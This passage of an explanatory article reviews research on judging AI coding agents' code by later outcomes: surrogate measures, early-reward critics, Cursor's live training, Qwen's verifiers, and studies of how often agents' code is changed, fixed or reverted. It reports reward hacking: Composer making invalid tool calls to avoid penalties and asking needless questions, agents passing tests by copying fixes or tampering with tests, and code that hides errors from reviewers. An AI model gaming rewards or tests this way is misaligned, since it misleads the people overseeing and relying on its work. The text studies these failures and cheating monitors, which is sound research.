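| Share of merged changes that really work after a year | 90% | 75% |
| Share of all changes that really work after a year | 54% | 52.5% |

The new model gets more changes merged partly because its code hides errors from reviewers, like the function that returned "ok" when the sales report's storage was full. The index predicts an improvement of 9 percentage points, but the real result is 1.5 points worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same reversal, called the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

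Merges can also correlate with reliability in past data because of a hidden common cause. For example, well-run projects may merge agents' changes readily and have few incidents. But a model that learned to get more changes merged wouldn't make any project better run.

Comparability can fail if the past data come from a different kind of work. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that the condition assumes the same relationship holds across data that may vary greatly. A critic trained on benchmark tasks, where nobody interrupts the agent, may be inaccurate on conversations in which users change their minds.

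These conditions are more likely to fail in training than in measurement. Comparing two finished models only requires reading the early measure, but training on that measure rewards any behaviour that raises it, including behaviour that does nothing for the late outcome. This is how reward hacking arises, in which the model scores well without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

One safeguard would be to test the surrogate on past experiments. A company that had released ten versions of a coding model to randomly chosen users could check whether the versions with better early scores also caused fewer incidents later. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers industry practice, distinguishes between surrogate indices estimated from observational data and those estimated from experiments.

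### Long tasks that end with a test

Some research on delayed rewards concerns a much shorter delay, which lasts only as long as the task. An agent may take a hundred steps before it submits its code, and the final tests can't run until then, but every task gets a result.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, tried to predict that result from an unfinished run. Their method, Contextual Early Reward, works in rounds:

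- The agent continues the task in eight different ways, for 20 steps each.
- A language model writes weighted criteria for this task and stage, such as whether the agent found the relevant code. It draws on lessons from similar past tasks with known test results.
- A judge scores every unfinished run on every criterion and cites its evidence.
- The weighted average is the run's score. The system extends the runs with the best scores and begins the next round.

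On SWE-bench Verified, the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 67.6% of tasks this way. It solved 63.4% with the best competing method, which read complete runs before choosing one, and 58.6% with a random choice.

The early score can also serve as a training reward. One experiment stopped each run after 40 steps and rewarded the model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with the early score instead of the test result. The trained model solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on complete runs and real test results. The margins of error (0.9 and 1.1 points) overlap slightly and don't include variation between training runs, so the two models may be equally good. But training with the early score used 52.7% fewer tokens.

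This worked although the early score was a rather weak predictor. In pairs of runs with different test results, it ranked the better run higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It probably made up for this by distinguishing between runs with the same test result. Training on test results discarded 34.3% of the groups of runs because every run in the group had the same result, while training on the early score discarded 9.9%.

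However, past test results shaped the criteria, so the score probably misses most of what the tests miss. Of 1,891 criteria that Yao and colleagues analysed, 0.3% concerned risks outside exploration, editing and validation. Security and behaviour under load would presumably be among those risks. Other critics depend on tests too. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic that was first trained to explain its verdicts on a small part of its data. It was then trained by judging the other 91.3%, which had unit-test results but no explanations.

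A test result also can't rank two programs that both pass. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) grades the successful runs against one another and shifts reward towards the better ones, aiming for maintainable code that is ready to merge. The main gains it reports are higher pass rates, more stable training and shorter runs, which are not direct evidence that the code is easier to maintain.

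### The OpenHands critic

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes that arrive after the agent has finished. Its data come from 38,241 real conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

They first cut the conversations into 151,837 segments. A segment begins with a user's message and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. If a user at the shop asks for a sales report, sees the result and then asks the agent to subtract refunds, the conversation has two segments.

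Next, they calculated how much of each segment's code remained in the final merged change:

- survival = (the segment's lines that remain in the merged change) ÷ (all lines that the segment added or modified)

Suppose the first segment adds 40 lines of code in one commit and 10 lines of tests in another. In the second segment, the agent replaces 12 of those code lines and 3 of those test lines with 15 new lines. The shop then merges everything. The first segment's survival is (28 + 7) ÷ 50 = 0.7, and the second segment's is 15 ÷ 15 = 1. A label based only on the merge would mark both segments as equally successful.

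The calculation compares lines by file and text, so a good line that someone moves to another file counts as lost. The researchers didn't score a segment when they couldn't tell which commits came from it. As a result, only about 4% of segments have a survival score, and about 6% have a label for whether the pull request was merged.

To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model label every segment for 24 kinds of behaviour. Thirteen concern the agent, such as misunderstanding the user's goal or skipping tests. Nine concern the user's response, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure faults. They gave the model the user's next message if there was one, but not the outcome of the pull request.

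Finally, they trained a small 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels and the survival outcome together. In a test on ten segments, this critic took about 1 second per segment, while o3 took 17. The critic therefore combines a few real outcomes with a faster approximation of o3's labels for every segment.

The labels had different meanings on benchmarks and in real use. The table shows how the success rate changed when o3 found a behaviour. Success on SWE-bench means passing the tests, while in real use it depends on what had happened to the code by the time of the merge.

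| Behaviour | SWE-bench | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the user's goal | −25 points | −5 points |
| Tested too little | −21 points | −1 point |
| Left the work incomplete | −21 points | +1 point |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 points | +6 points |
| User asked to remove or undo work | no users | −13 points |

The one-point differences could be chance. Users may have tested the code themselves, or asked the agent to complete it in a later segment without replacing the existing code. But faults that more testing would have found may also have been merged, and measuring survival can't detect them. If that happened often, survival is a poor measure of whether code works.

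### What the critic's scores are worth

The researchers measured the critic with AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A critic trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.45 for survival and 0.48 for merges, no better than guessing. The best critic with real-world training scored 0.69 for survival, so it would rank a success above a failure about 7 times in 10.

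Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is poorly aligned with real outcomes. This is plausible and consistent with a failure of comparability. But the benchmark-only critic learned from just 4,238 runs and was also bad at choosing between runs on SWE-bench, so it may simply have been a weak critic.

An AUC of 0.69 is useful for ranking but not for deciding which code to trust. Accepting every segment in the survival test would have been right 54% of the time. The segments that the critic accepted were successes 60% of the time (its precision), and it accepted 87% of all successes. For 1,000 segments, that works out as follows:

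| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 470 | 313 |
| Critic rejects | 70 | 147 |

A developer who read only the work the critic accepted would still find that 40% of it failed, compared with 46% of all the work. The critic would miss about two thirds of the failures.

The researchers also report that training on survival worked better than training on merges, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.58. But each critic was tested on the outcome it had trained on, and survival may just be easier to predict. Without the behaviour labels, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. The result also depended heavily on the cut-off for success. The 0.69 comes from counting only a survival of exactly 1 as a success, which would make the shop's first segment a failure. A critic trained with a cut-off of 0.5 scored 0.54.

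The critic was more helpful for choosing among several attempts. Each SWE-bench task had eight runs, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed, the run the critic chose was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the critic raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%, a smaller gain because the choice makes no difference when all eight runs succeed or all fail. Success here means passing tests, so these results don't show that the critic can find the run with the fewest faults in production.

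The critic could also save work by accepting the first run that scored above 0.5. This took an average of 1.35 runs and reportedly gained 17.7 points over random selection. That gain should be interpreted with some caution, because the benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points in the same test even though it did worse than chance when choosing among all eight runs.

The behaviour labels may not be enough without training on outcomes. When Yao and colleagues gave a language model the same fixed list as grading criteria, its choices were no better than random.

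Wang and colleagues then used the critic to choose training examples for a coding model. The model solved 233 of 500 tasks before this training and 239 after it. The difference could easily be noise, because chance alone would move each count by about 11. Training on examples with a known survival of 1 instead raised the count to 252. This suggests that choosing examples by their real outcome worked better than choosing them by the critic's prediction, though that difference is also fairly small.

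### Why the label stops at the merge

Merge survival is measured at the merge, so nothing that happens in production can change it. For example, if the user and the reviewer both miss that the card function charges twice when a customer double-clicks, every line survives and the segment scores 1. The critic then learns from it as an example of good work.

The label records what people noticed and changed before the merge. A critic trained on it is in effect a fast imitation of users and reviewers, including their oversights. It can catch some departures from the specification, and it can catch misread intent because users correct that in conversation. It is unlikely to learn about environment or load faults unless they appear while the user is still working with the agent. Wang and colleagues treat survival as a noisy training signal rather than as proof of correctness.

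Adding production incidents to the labels would be difficult because incidents are rare. If one merged change in 500 caused an incident, the 5,349 segments with a survival score would include about 11 examples. A critic could learn little from 11 examples about what makes a change dangerous, especially if each incident had a different cause.

### Cursor's training on live responses

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on users' responses as they come in. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

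- Users work with the current version of the model, and the editor records how they respond.
- Cursor turns these responses, which cover billions of tokens, into rewards.
- It adjusts the model's weights accordingly.
- It runs the new version on its own benchmarks to look for serious regressions.
- If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is about the model Cursor is training or one very close to it. Feedback on an older version is harder to use because the newer one may behave differently.

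In a randomised comparison with users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reports these results for its own product, without margins of error or starting rates, and doesn't say how long an edit had to stay to count. If 10% of responses had drawn dissatisfied follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%.

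Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward, one of which involved invalid requests to its tools. Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a request, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. This exploit is harder to separate from good behaviour, because asking is often right, for example about refunds. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so asking a question carried no risk. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is the better choice. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

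Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. Yet the team says it caught the needless questions through monitoring, while users' responses alone had been pushing the model in the wrong direction.

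### The Qwen team's four verifiers

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, is less optimistic. It argues that every automatic check only approximates what the person wants, that the gap widens as a model trains against the check, and that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves. The team tried four kinds of verifier.

| Verifier | Tasks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
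| Tests, with a monitor for cheating | Repairs to existing projects | Solutions obtained by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of runs. |
| A system that operates the page in a browser | Websites | The score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. |
| Users' replies | Everyday work of software engineers | The score on a private benchmark was 28.1%, against 14.8% for plain imitation. |
| An agent that inspects the whole program | Programs written from scratch | Training on selected examples scored 23.5, against 21.6 for a random selection of equal size. |

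The browser-based verifier replaced judges that read the source code and looked at screenshots. Models had learned to get higher scores from those judges by writing longer and longer code. The verifier clicks the buttons and grades what the page does, so extra code doesn't help. Early versions of the agent that inspects whole programs sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failing tests. Using only the examples this agent selected also helped less than using all of them, which scored 24.75 with about twice as much data.

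The work on users' replies comes closest to downstream feedback. The team collected 125,528 records of Alibaba's senior engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model classified each reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. It had to quote its evidence, choose neutral when in doubt, and note separately whether a complaint was fair. It classified 76.6% of replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Among the reasons for negative replies, 56.6% were errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% were misunderstandings.

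The team decided against distilling these replies into a reward model. Its argument is that what users want is too varied for a fixed predictor, and that a stronger model would learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. It trained the coding model directly on the classified conversations instead. For each passage of the assistant's work, the method calculates:

- *r* = the sum, over the passage, of log(probability under the new model) − log(probability under the original model)

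A positive *r* means training has made the passage more likely. The method raises *r*, relative to a running average, for passages users approved of and lowers it for passages they rejected. It trains the model on neutral passages by ordinary imitation.

A predictor is still involved, because a language model decides which replies are negative. But the coding model never tests thousands of new answers against that classifier, so it has less opportunity to find the classifier's weaknesses.

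This training beat plain imitation of the same conversations on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 59.8%, against 54.2% for imitation. The largest gain, 13.3 percentage points, came on Alibaba's private benchmark, which nobody outside the company can check. The conversations also came from inside Alibaba, so the model may have learned company-specific habits that raise its score on this benchmark. That would help Alibaba's engineers, but other users would probably benefit less. None of the five benchmarks measures whether code caused problems later.

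The result on cheating concerns the verifier that uses tests, which some agents passed by finding an existing fix instead of working one out, or by interfering with the tests. The monitor checks the record of each run and lowers the reward when it detects cheating. Another model regularly reviews recent runs for new ways of cheating, which the team adds to the monitor's list.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed without detected cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which includes runs that passed by cheating, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a team that watched only that rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

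The 0.56% includes only cheating that the monitor recognises, which the model had been trained to avoid. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a shift to cheating that the monitor misses. The program analysis experiments had the same problem, because the security analyser served as both reward and judge. An independent review of a random sample of the passing runs would give a better estimate of how often the model cheats.

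### Faults that users do not notice

Cursor's argument that real users are harder to fool is convincing for faults users can see, especially misread intent, because the user knows whether the report should subtract refunds. Misunderstandings made up more than a fifth of the reasons for complaint in the Qwen team's data, so users do report them in practice.

But Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback from users within an hour of suggesting an edit. *Evaluating for the long term* defines even a short-run effect as one measured after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. In the pairs of changes Patel and colleagues collected, the repair came a median of 88 days after the defect. Many of the faults Gazzola and colleagues examined gave ordinary users no sign that anything was wrong. Feedback given within an hour can't reflect a fault that hasn't been triggered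 yet, such as a double charge that no customer has encountered.

The reward may favour code that hides its faults. A user will complain about a sales function that stops with an error, but not about one that returns "ok" and loses the sale. Training on users' reactions makes the second kind of code more likely. Nobody has shown that this happened to Composer, but training on tests alone had a similar effect on injection flaws in the program-analysis experiments.

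The Qwen team's method has a related problem when users don't complain. A neutral reply often means the work was fine and the user has moved on to the next request, but it can also mean the user didn't notice a fault. Since the method trains the model to imitate neutral passages, the model will learn some of those faults too.

Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and users to respond less often, but to a complete result. That feedback should expose more faults than a reaction to a single edit, but only faults that are visible when the user looks. For leaked keys and injection flaws, an analyser can add a penalty even if nobody notices the problem.

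Evidence of faults that appear only in production arrives too late for a fast training cycle. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 400 versions in 88 days. By then, an incident would be weak evidence of how the current model behaves, but a critic could still be trained on the faulty code if someone had traced the incident to it.

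## Studies of code after it is merged

A five-hour training cycle ends long before next year's tax change, but researchers have more time to study faults like the duplicated tax rule. They can introduce the later change themselves, or read the histories of real projects to see which code developers had to return to.

### Staging a later change

To test before release whether the shop's code is easy to change, someone could ask a developer who has never seen it to add a new tax rate, then check that refunds are still correct. Borg and colleagues used a similar design in *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial in which developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. In two 2026 benchmarks, SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI, agents make the later changes instead, repeatedly modifying the same codebase.

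A staged change exposes a maintainability fault only if it touches the faulty part. A new tax rate would reveal a duplicated tax rule, but a new layout for the sales report wouldn't. A long series of changes touches more of the code and lets small problems build up. But if an agent makes those changes and does badly, the cause may be the agent rather than the code it inherited. Finding out which would require the same agent to make the same changes to a better-organised version of the code.

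Real projects give some reason to expect such faults. He and colleagues studied 807 GitHub repositories and found that development sped up temporarily after a project adopted the Cursor editor and later slowed down, as summarised in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026). *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found long-term rises of 30% in analyser warnings and 41% in code complexity. Part of this may come from having more code. A tool can measure complexity on the day of the merge, so a team could see a warning sign before development slows.

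### How researchers follow a line

To find out how long an agent's code lasts, researchers take each line that a merged change added and look for the first later commit that changed or deleted it. This post-merge retention covers the period after the merge, whereas merge survival, the training label for the OpenHands critic, only covers the period up to it. Researchers can trace lines this way because most projects use Git, which records the lines each commit added and removed. Git's blame command also shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

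Tracking a line of code by its number can produce false reports of modifications. In the shop's `daily_total` function, the addition is on the fourth line. If a developer inserts an import at the top of the file, the addition moves to the fifth line, and a program that checks only the fourth will find the start of the loop there and report a modification. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared this method with one that follows the line through moves and renames. One author checked about 300 lines by hand and found that only 35.9% of the modifications reported by the line-number method had really happened, compared with 98.7% for the other method, which missed about 7% of real modifications.

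Even a perfect record of changes says little about faults on its own.

| Later event at the shop | What the history contains | Was the merged code faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer makes the report subtract refunds. | A changed line, in a commit labelled as a fix | Yes |
| Nobody notices that the report adds refunds. | An unchanged line | Yes |
| The shop starts selling in a second currency. | A changed line, in a commit labelled as a feature | No |
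| A formatting program tidies the file. | Many changed lines | No |
| The shop stops using the report and deletes the file. | Deleted lines | Unknown |

Code with an undiscovered fault therefore counts as retained. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also leave an agent's file alone because they find it hard to understand, or because nothing in production uses it. Many changes also depend more on the file than on the quality of the code. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), their earlier study of the same repositories, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agents' code someone would later modify. A model given only a file's size and recent changes did better (AUC 0.78) than one given the code (0.70).

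### What a hazard ratio measures

Some lines in these studies have been in the codebase for a year and others for a week, so the share that has changed can be misleading. Researchers instead compare hazards, where the hazard is the chance that someone changes a line in the next short period if nobody has changed it yet. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for human lines.

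Suppose a software team merges 1,000 lines written by humans and 1,000 written by agents on the same day. Of the lines not yet changed, developers change 1% of the human-written ones and 1.5% of the agent-written ones each week.

- hazard ratio = 1.5% ÷ 1% = 1.5
- human lines unchanged after 26 weeks = 1,000 × 0.99²⁶ ≈ 770
- agent lines unchanged after 26 weeks = 1,000 × 0.985²⁶ ≈ 675

After half a year, developers have changed 325 agent lines and 230 human lines, a ratio of about 1.4. A line that the shop merged three weeks before the study ended would count as unchanged for those three weeks and then drop out of the calculation.

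### How often agents' code changes

Xia and Miller followed the lines added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They compared agent-written lines only with human-written lines in the same repository and adjusted for the type of file. The hazard ratio for any modification was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the data are consistent with agent lines being modified at a rate anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher than human lines. At the end, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged, but the agent lines were generally newer, so there had been less time to change them.

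Sawada and colleagues counted changes file by file. They took 508 files that agents had created and 508 that people had created in the same 100 repositories over the same period, and followed each for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human-created files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole study the agents' files received 9% fewer commits (1,543 against 1,695).

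According to the summary by Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found the opposite. They checked whether commits kept all their added lines for three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept them more often than commits by any of the five agents studied, though the differences were small.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues weighted every pull request equally and found that developers changed agents' code later than human code (hazard ratio 0.83). They found no significant difference in the same data when they weighted every line equally.

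### Why the studies disagree

To see how much such choices matter, Rahman and colleagues reanalysed the 854,139 lines from that study, which 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 repositories. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, each with a different combination of ways to follow lines, count them and compare agents with people. Half of the versions covered Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and half covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers usually supervise more closely.

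A single pull request strongly affected the results for Devin. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study, and developers later changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. If every line counts equally, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90, so its code seems to last slightly longer than human code. The ratio is 1.19 if every pull request counts equally, and 1.56 if every block of adjacent lines does. Counting by line without the pdfme change gives 1.42. Each way of counting is reasonable, but counting by line with pdfme included is less suited to estimating how long a typical contribution lasts, because one contribution makes up two fifths of the lines.

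Generated files can distort the figures for human-written code in the same way. Projects often store files that a program has built from other code, and each rebuild replaces many lines at once. By the end of the study, developers had changed 46.5% of human-written lines if generated files and copied libraries are included, and 25.0% if they are excluded.

The estimate of uncertainty mattered most for Devin. If a developer rewrites a module of 5,000 lines, 5,000 lines change, but they all reflect one decision. A calculation that treats each line as independent will greatly overstate how much it knows. The alternative is to cluster the errors by repository, which allows for the fact that lines in one project tend to change together. For Devin's ratio of 0.896, the two methods give very different intervals:

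- 95% interval = hazard ratio × e^(±1.96 × standard error)
- independent lines, standard error 0.008: 0.88 to 0.91
- errors clustered by repository, standard error 0.38: 0.43 to 1.89

The first interval seems to show that Devin's code lasts longer than human code. Under the second, developers could be changing Devin's code anywhere from less than half as often as human code to nearly twice as often.

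When the analysis treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications that compared Devin's code with human code from all repositories found that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When errors were clustered by repository, only 3 did. Rahman and colleagues also randomly shuffled the labels for who had written each pull request, and 35% of the shuffles produced at least 3 such results, so the 3 are not evidence of a real difference.

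None of the 22 specifications that compared Devin's code with human code in the same repository showed a statistically significant difference with clustered standard errors. But only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if developers changed Devin's code at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate for human code. It would probably have missed a difference large enough to matter to most teams.

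The result for the supervised agents is more stable. With clustered standard errors, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 specifications, and the reverse was true in one. Copilot accounts for most of this effect. Its lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 compared with human lines in the same projects, while code from the other three agents did not differ significantly from human code.

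These findings explain much of the disagreement. When Rahman and colleagues applied a version of Popescu and colleagues' method to their own data, code from Claude Code and Devin again kept fewer of its lines after three weeks than human code did. When they compared agents and people only within the same repositories, those differences disappeared. The gap between agents and people can vary widely from project to project. In weave, developers changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines, while in mini-qr they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human lines. A comparison that pools projects may therefore be measuring which projects people use each agent in.

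### Whether agents' code needs more fixes

The reason a line was changed is better evidence of a defect than how soon it was changed. Xia and Miller sorted commits by purpose, using the types of file changed and the words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. Agents' lines received corrective changes at 1.49 times the rate of human lines (confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

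Two other groups reached conflicting results. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a follow-up fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. But Sawada and colleagues counted 181 bug-fix commits to agents' files, compared with 284 to the same number of human files. Later changes to the agents' files more often added features.

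The labels are a weak point in all these studies. One commit in Rahman and colleagues' data has a message that begins with "fix:" but describes a code style update made to pass an automated check. It changed 128 lines written by Devin, 111 of them only in names, values or formatting. A rule that looks for the word "fix" counts all 128 lines as corrected, although the program had worked before. Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand, and language models agreed with those labels much better than the study's keyword rules did.

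They then ran a version of Xia and Miller's analysis with both kinds of label. Agents' code received fewer corrective changes than human code with keyword labels (a ratio of 0.68) and more with language-model labels (1.37), but neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's own rules agreed almost perfectly with one author's labels on 100 commits, so they were probably better than these keyword rules.

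Labels could also create a difference if agents use words associated with bug fixes more freely than humans do and mostly change their own code. Agents' lines would then collect more "fixes" even if they contained no more faults. In Xia and Miller's data, agents themselves made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found that 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects.

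Xia and Miller's study is still the best evidence that agents' code needs more repairs. It compares code within projects, allows for lines that change together, and includes newer agents than the other studies. But the lower end of its interval is close to 1, and nobody has found a significant effect in other data using the same method.

Xia and Miller also asked whether projects with more agent code spend more time on repairs. When agents' share of a codebase was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. For example, a 30% share of corrective commits would rise to about 31.6%. Human developers' commits followed the same pattern, so agents' wording habits can't fully explain it. The analysis adjusts for the number of commits and each project's usual level, but Xia and Miller mention no adjustment for the calendar month,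 so anything else that changed over the year could have contributed.

Review may reduce the extra maintenance that agents' code needs. For every 10 percentage points more of a project's pull requests that were merged without review, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance of all kinds relative to human code. Xia and Miller see a wider pattern of weak safeguards going with more maintenance, but their estimate for testing doesn't seem to fit it. Projects that changed more test files had, if anything, a higher maintenance burden. Together, the six project traits they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

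### Warnings that were available at the merge

Xia and Miller also ran analysers on the code at each commit. For the same number of source lines, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as human commits, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the reverse in an earlier set of pull requests, where 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password in the source file, compared with 4.6% of the human ones.

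The two studies cover different agents. Most of Kraishan's pull requests came from Codex, which had a low rate of 2.5%. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its pull requests were also much larger, which gives each one more chances to contain a match. Neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit what the tools flagged. The tools could have raised all of these warnings before the merge, so any that are real security faults are cases of neglected information.

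### Tracing a fix to its cause

Counting fixes doesn't show which change introduced a fault. Researchers usually trace this with a method called SZZ, which works backwards from the repair:

- Find a commit that appears to fix a bug.
- Take the lines that it changed or deleted.
- Use blame to find the commit that last changed those lines before the fix.
- Treat that earlier commit as the cause.

If a developer changes `total = total + t.amount` so that the report subtracts refunds, blame correctly leads to the agent's commit. But if someone had renamed `total` in the meantime, blame would lead to the commit that renamed it. The result also depends on how the software compares two versions of a file. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which changing only that comparison method altered the result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

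Missing code is harder to trace. A developer might repair the double charge by adding a check that blocks a second request, which leaves the method no changed line to trace back. This could be a common problem, since the study at BGL BNP Paribas classed most post-release bugs as omissions. The method can also wrongly identify code that was correct when it was written as the source of a bug. If the payment provider introduces the "pending" reply after release, the method will trace the repair to a commit whose author couldn't have known about that reply.

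Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler version of SZZ that looks at files, not lines. For each human bug fix, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file:

- ratio = (share of human bug fixes that directly follow an agent's commit to the file) ÷ (agent's share of all commits in the project)

Chance would produce a ratio of 1. The researchers found ratios of 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, which they consider evidence against the idea that agents introduce more defects than people.

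That conclusion seems too strong. The calculation counts only fixes by people, while Xia and Miller found that agents make nearly half of the bug-fix changes to lines that agents wrote. Leaving out fixes by agents makes agents look better. The ratio would also be low if agents mostly worked on new files that few people used yet.

Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against the usual line-based method on 357 pairs of fixes and files. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person was responsible. But the line-based method identified an agent as responsible in only 1.1% of the pairs, or about four, so naming a person in every case would also have matched it almost 99% of the time.

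### Reverts

A revert undoes an earlier change. It is a clearer sign of trouble than an ordinary edit, because someone decided that the project was better off without the change. The table's figures per pull request come from Kraishan, who looked for reverts within 90 days of the merge, and its figures per commit come from Khosravani and Mockus.

| Agent | Unit | Agent's revert rate | Human revert rate |
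|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Pull request | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Pull request | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Pull request | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Copilot | Pull request | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Pull request | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Commit | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | Commit | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | Commit | 0.17% | 0.90% |

Kraishan studied 37,623 pull requests, of which about 26,000 had been merged and had a full 90 days of history. Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. They differed more from each other than either did from people, so an average for "AI code" would hide most of what a team wants to know when choosing a tool.

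The rates are less reliable than they look. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most changes, searched for later commits to that file, and counted those whose messages looked like reverts. A commit that undid some other change to the same file could therefore count against the pull request, while a rewrite of the code would not be counted if the developer didn't use the word "revert". Files that change often would produce more false matches, which may help explain why the rates are so much higher than those per commit, although a pull request can also contain several commits.

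Another weakness of the comparison with people is that many of the agents' pull requests came from different projects. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agents' pull requests, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those repositories. Codex's revert rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of them came from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison. That rate may reflect Codex having worked in projects where reverts are rare.

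Kraishan reports a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 lines changed after a merge by Claude Code, compared with 5.3 after a merge by a person. But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. If a pull request of each size received three follow-up commits to its main file, the rates would be 0.6 and 5.8. Nearly the whole difference could therefore come from dividing by the size of the change.

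Even when the revert rate is accurate and stays flat, the number of failures can grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of 802 developers, reports that output doubled while the revert rate stayed flat. If developers merge twice as many changes and the same share fails, they have twice as many failures to deal with. The revert rate also includes only faults found during the measurement period. A 90-day window would have missed nearly half of the repairs that Patel and colleagues collected.

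### Different tasks and uncertain authors

Nobody assigned the tasks in these projects at random. A maintainer may give an agent small, well-described jobs and keep the difficult ones, which would make the agent's code look sound. Another may use an agent for throwaway experiments.

Khosravani and Mockus compared Devin's pull requests with the commits the agent made directly. New features made up 45% of the pull requests but 21% of the commits, while fixes made up 27% and 46%, respectively. A study of only the pull requests would therefore describe a different mix of work from a study of only the direct commits.

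The choice of source also affects how heavily each agent is represented. Kraishan, Sawada and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all relied on AIDev, a widely used dataset that identifies agents by their pull requests. It contains 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits instead and found 850,157 commits from Claude Code and 843 from Codex.

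Some of the "human" code probably comes from agents too. Searching for Claude Code's own account would have found only 3.3% of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus attributed to it. Most carried a developer's name and mentioned Claude only in the commit message. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 supposedly human pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship, while another 21% came from automatic programs such as dependency updaters. They couldn't detect developers who pasted in a model's code without saying so. Counting AI-written code as human tends to make any real difference between the two look smaller.

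Most of this code is also old by the standards of the field. The agents' work in the AIDev studies dates from before August 2025. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, but faults in the newest code had little time to appear. The projects are public and most are fairly popular, so their code may get more attention than a company's internal tool would, and more of its faults may be found.

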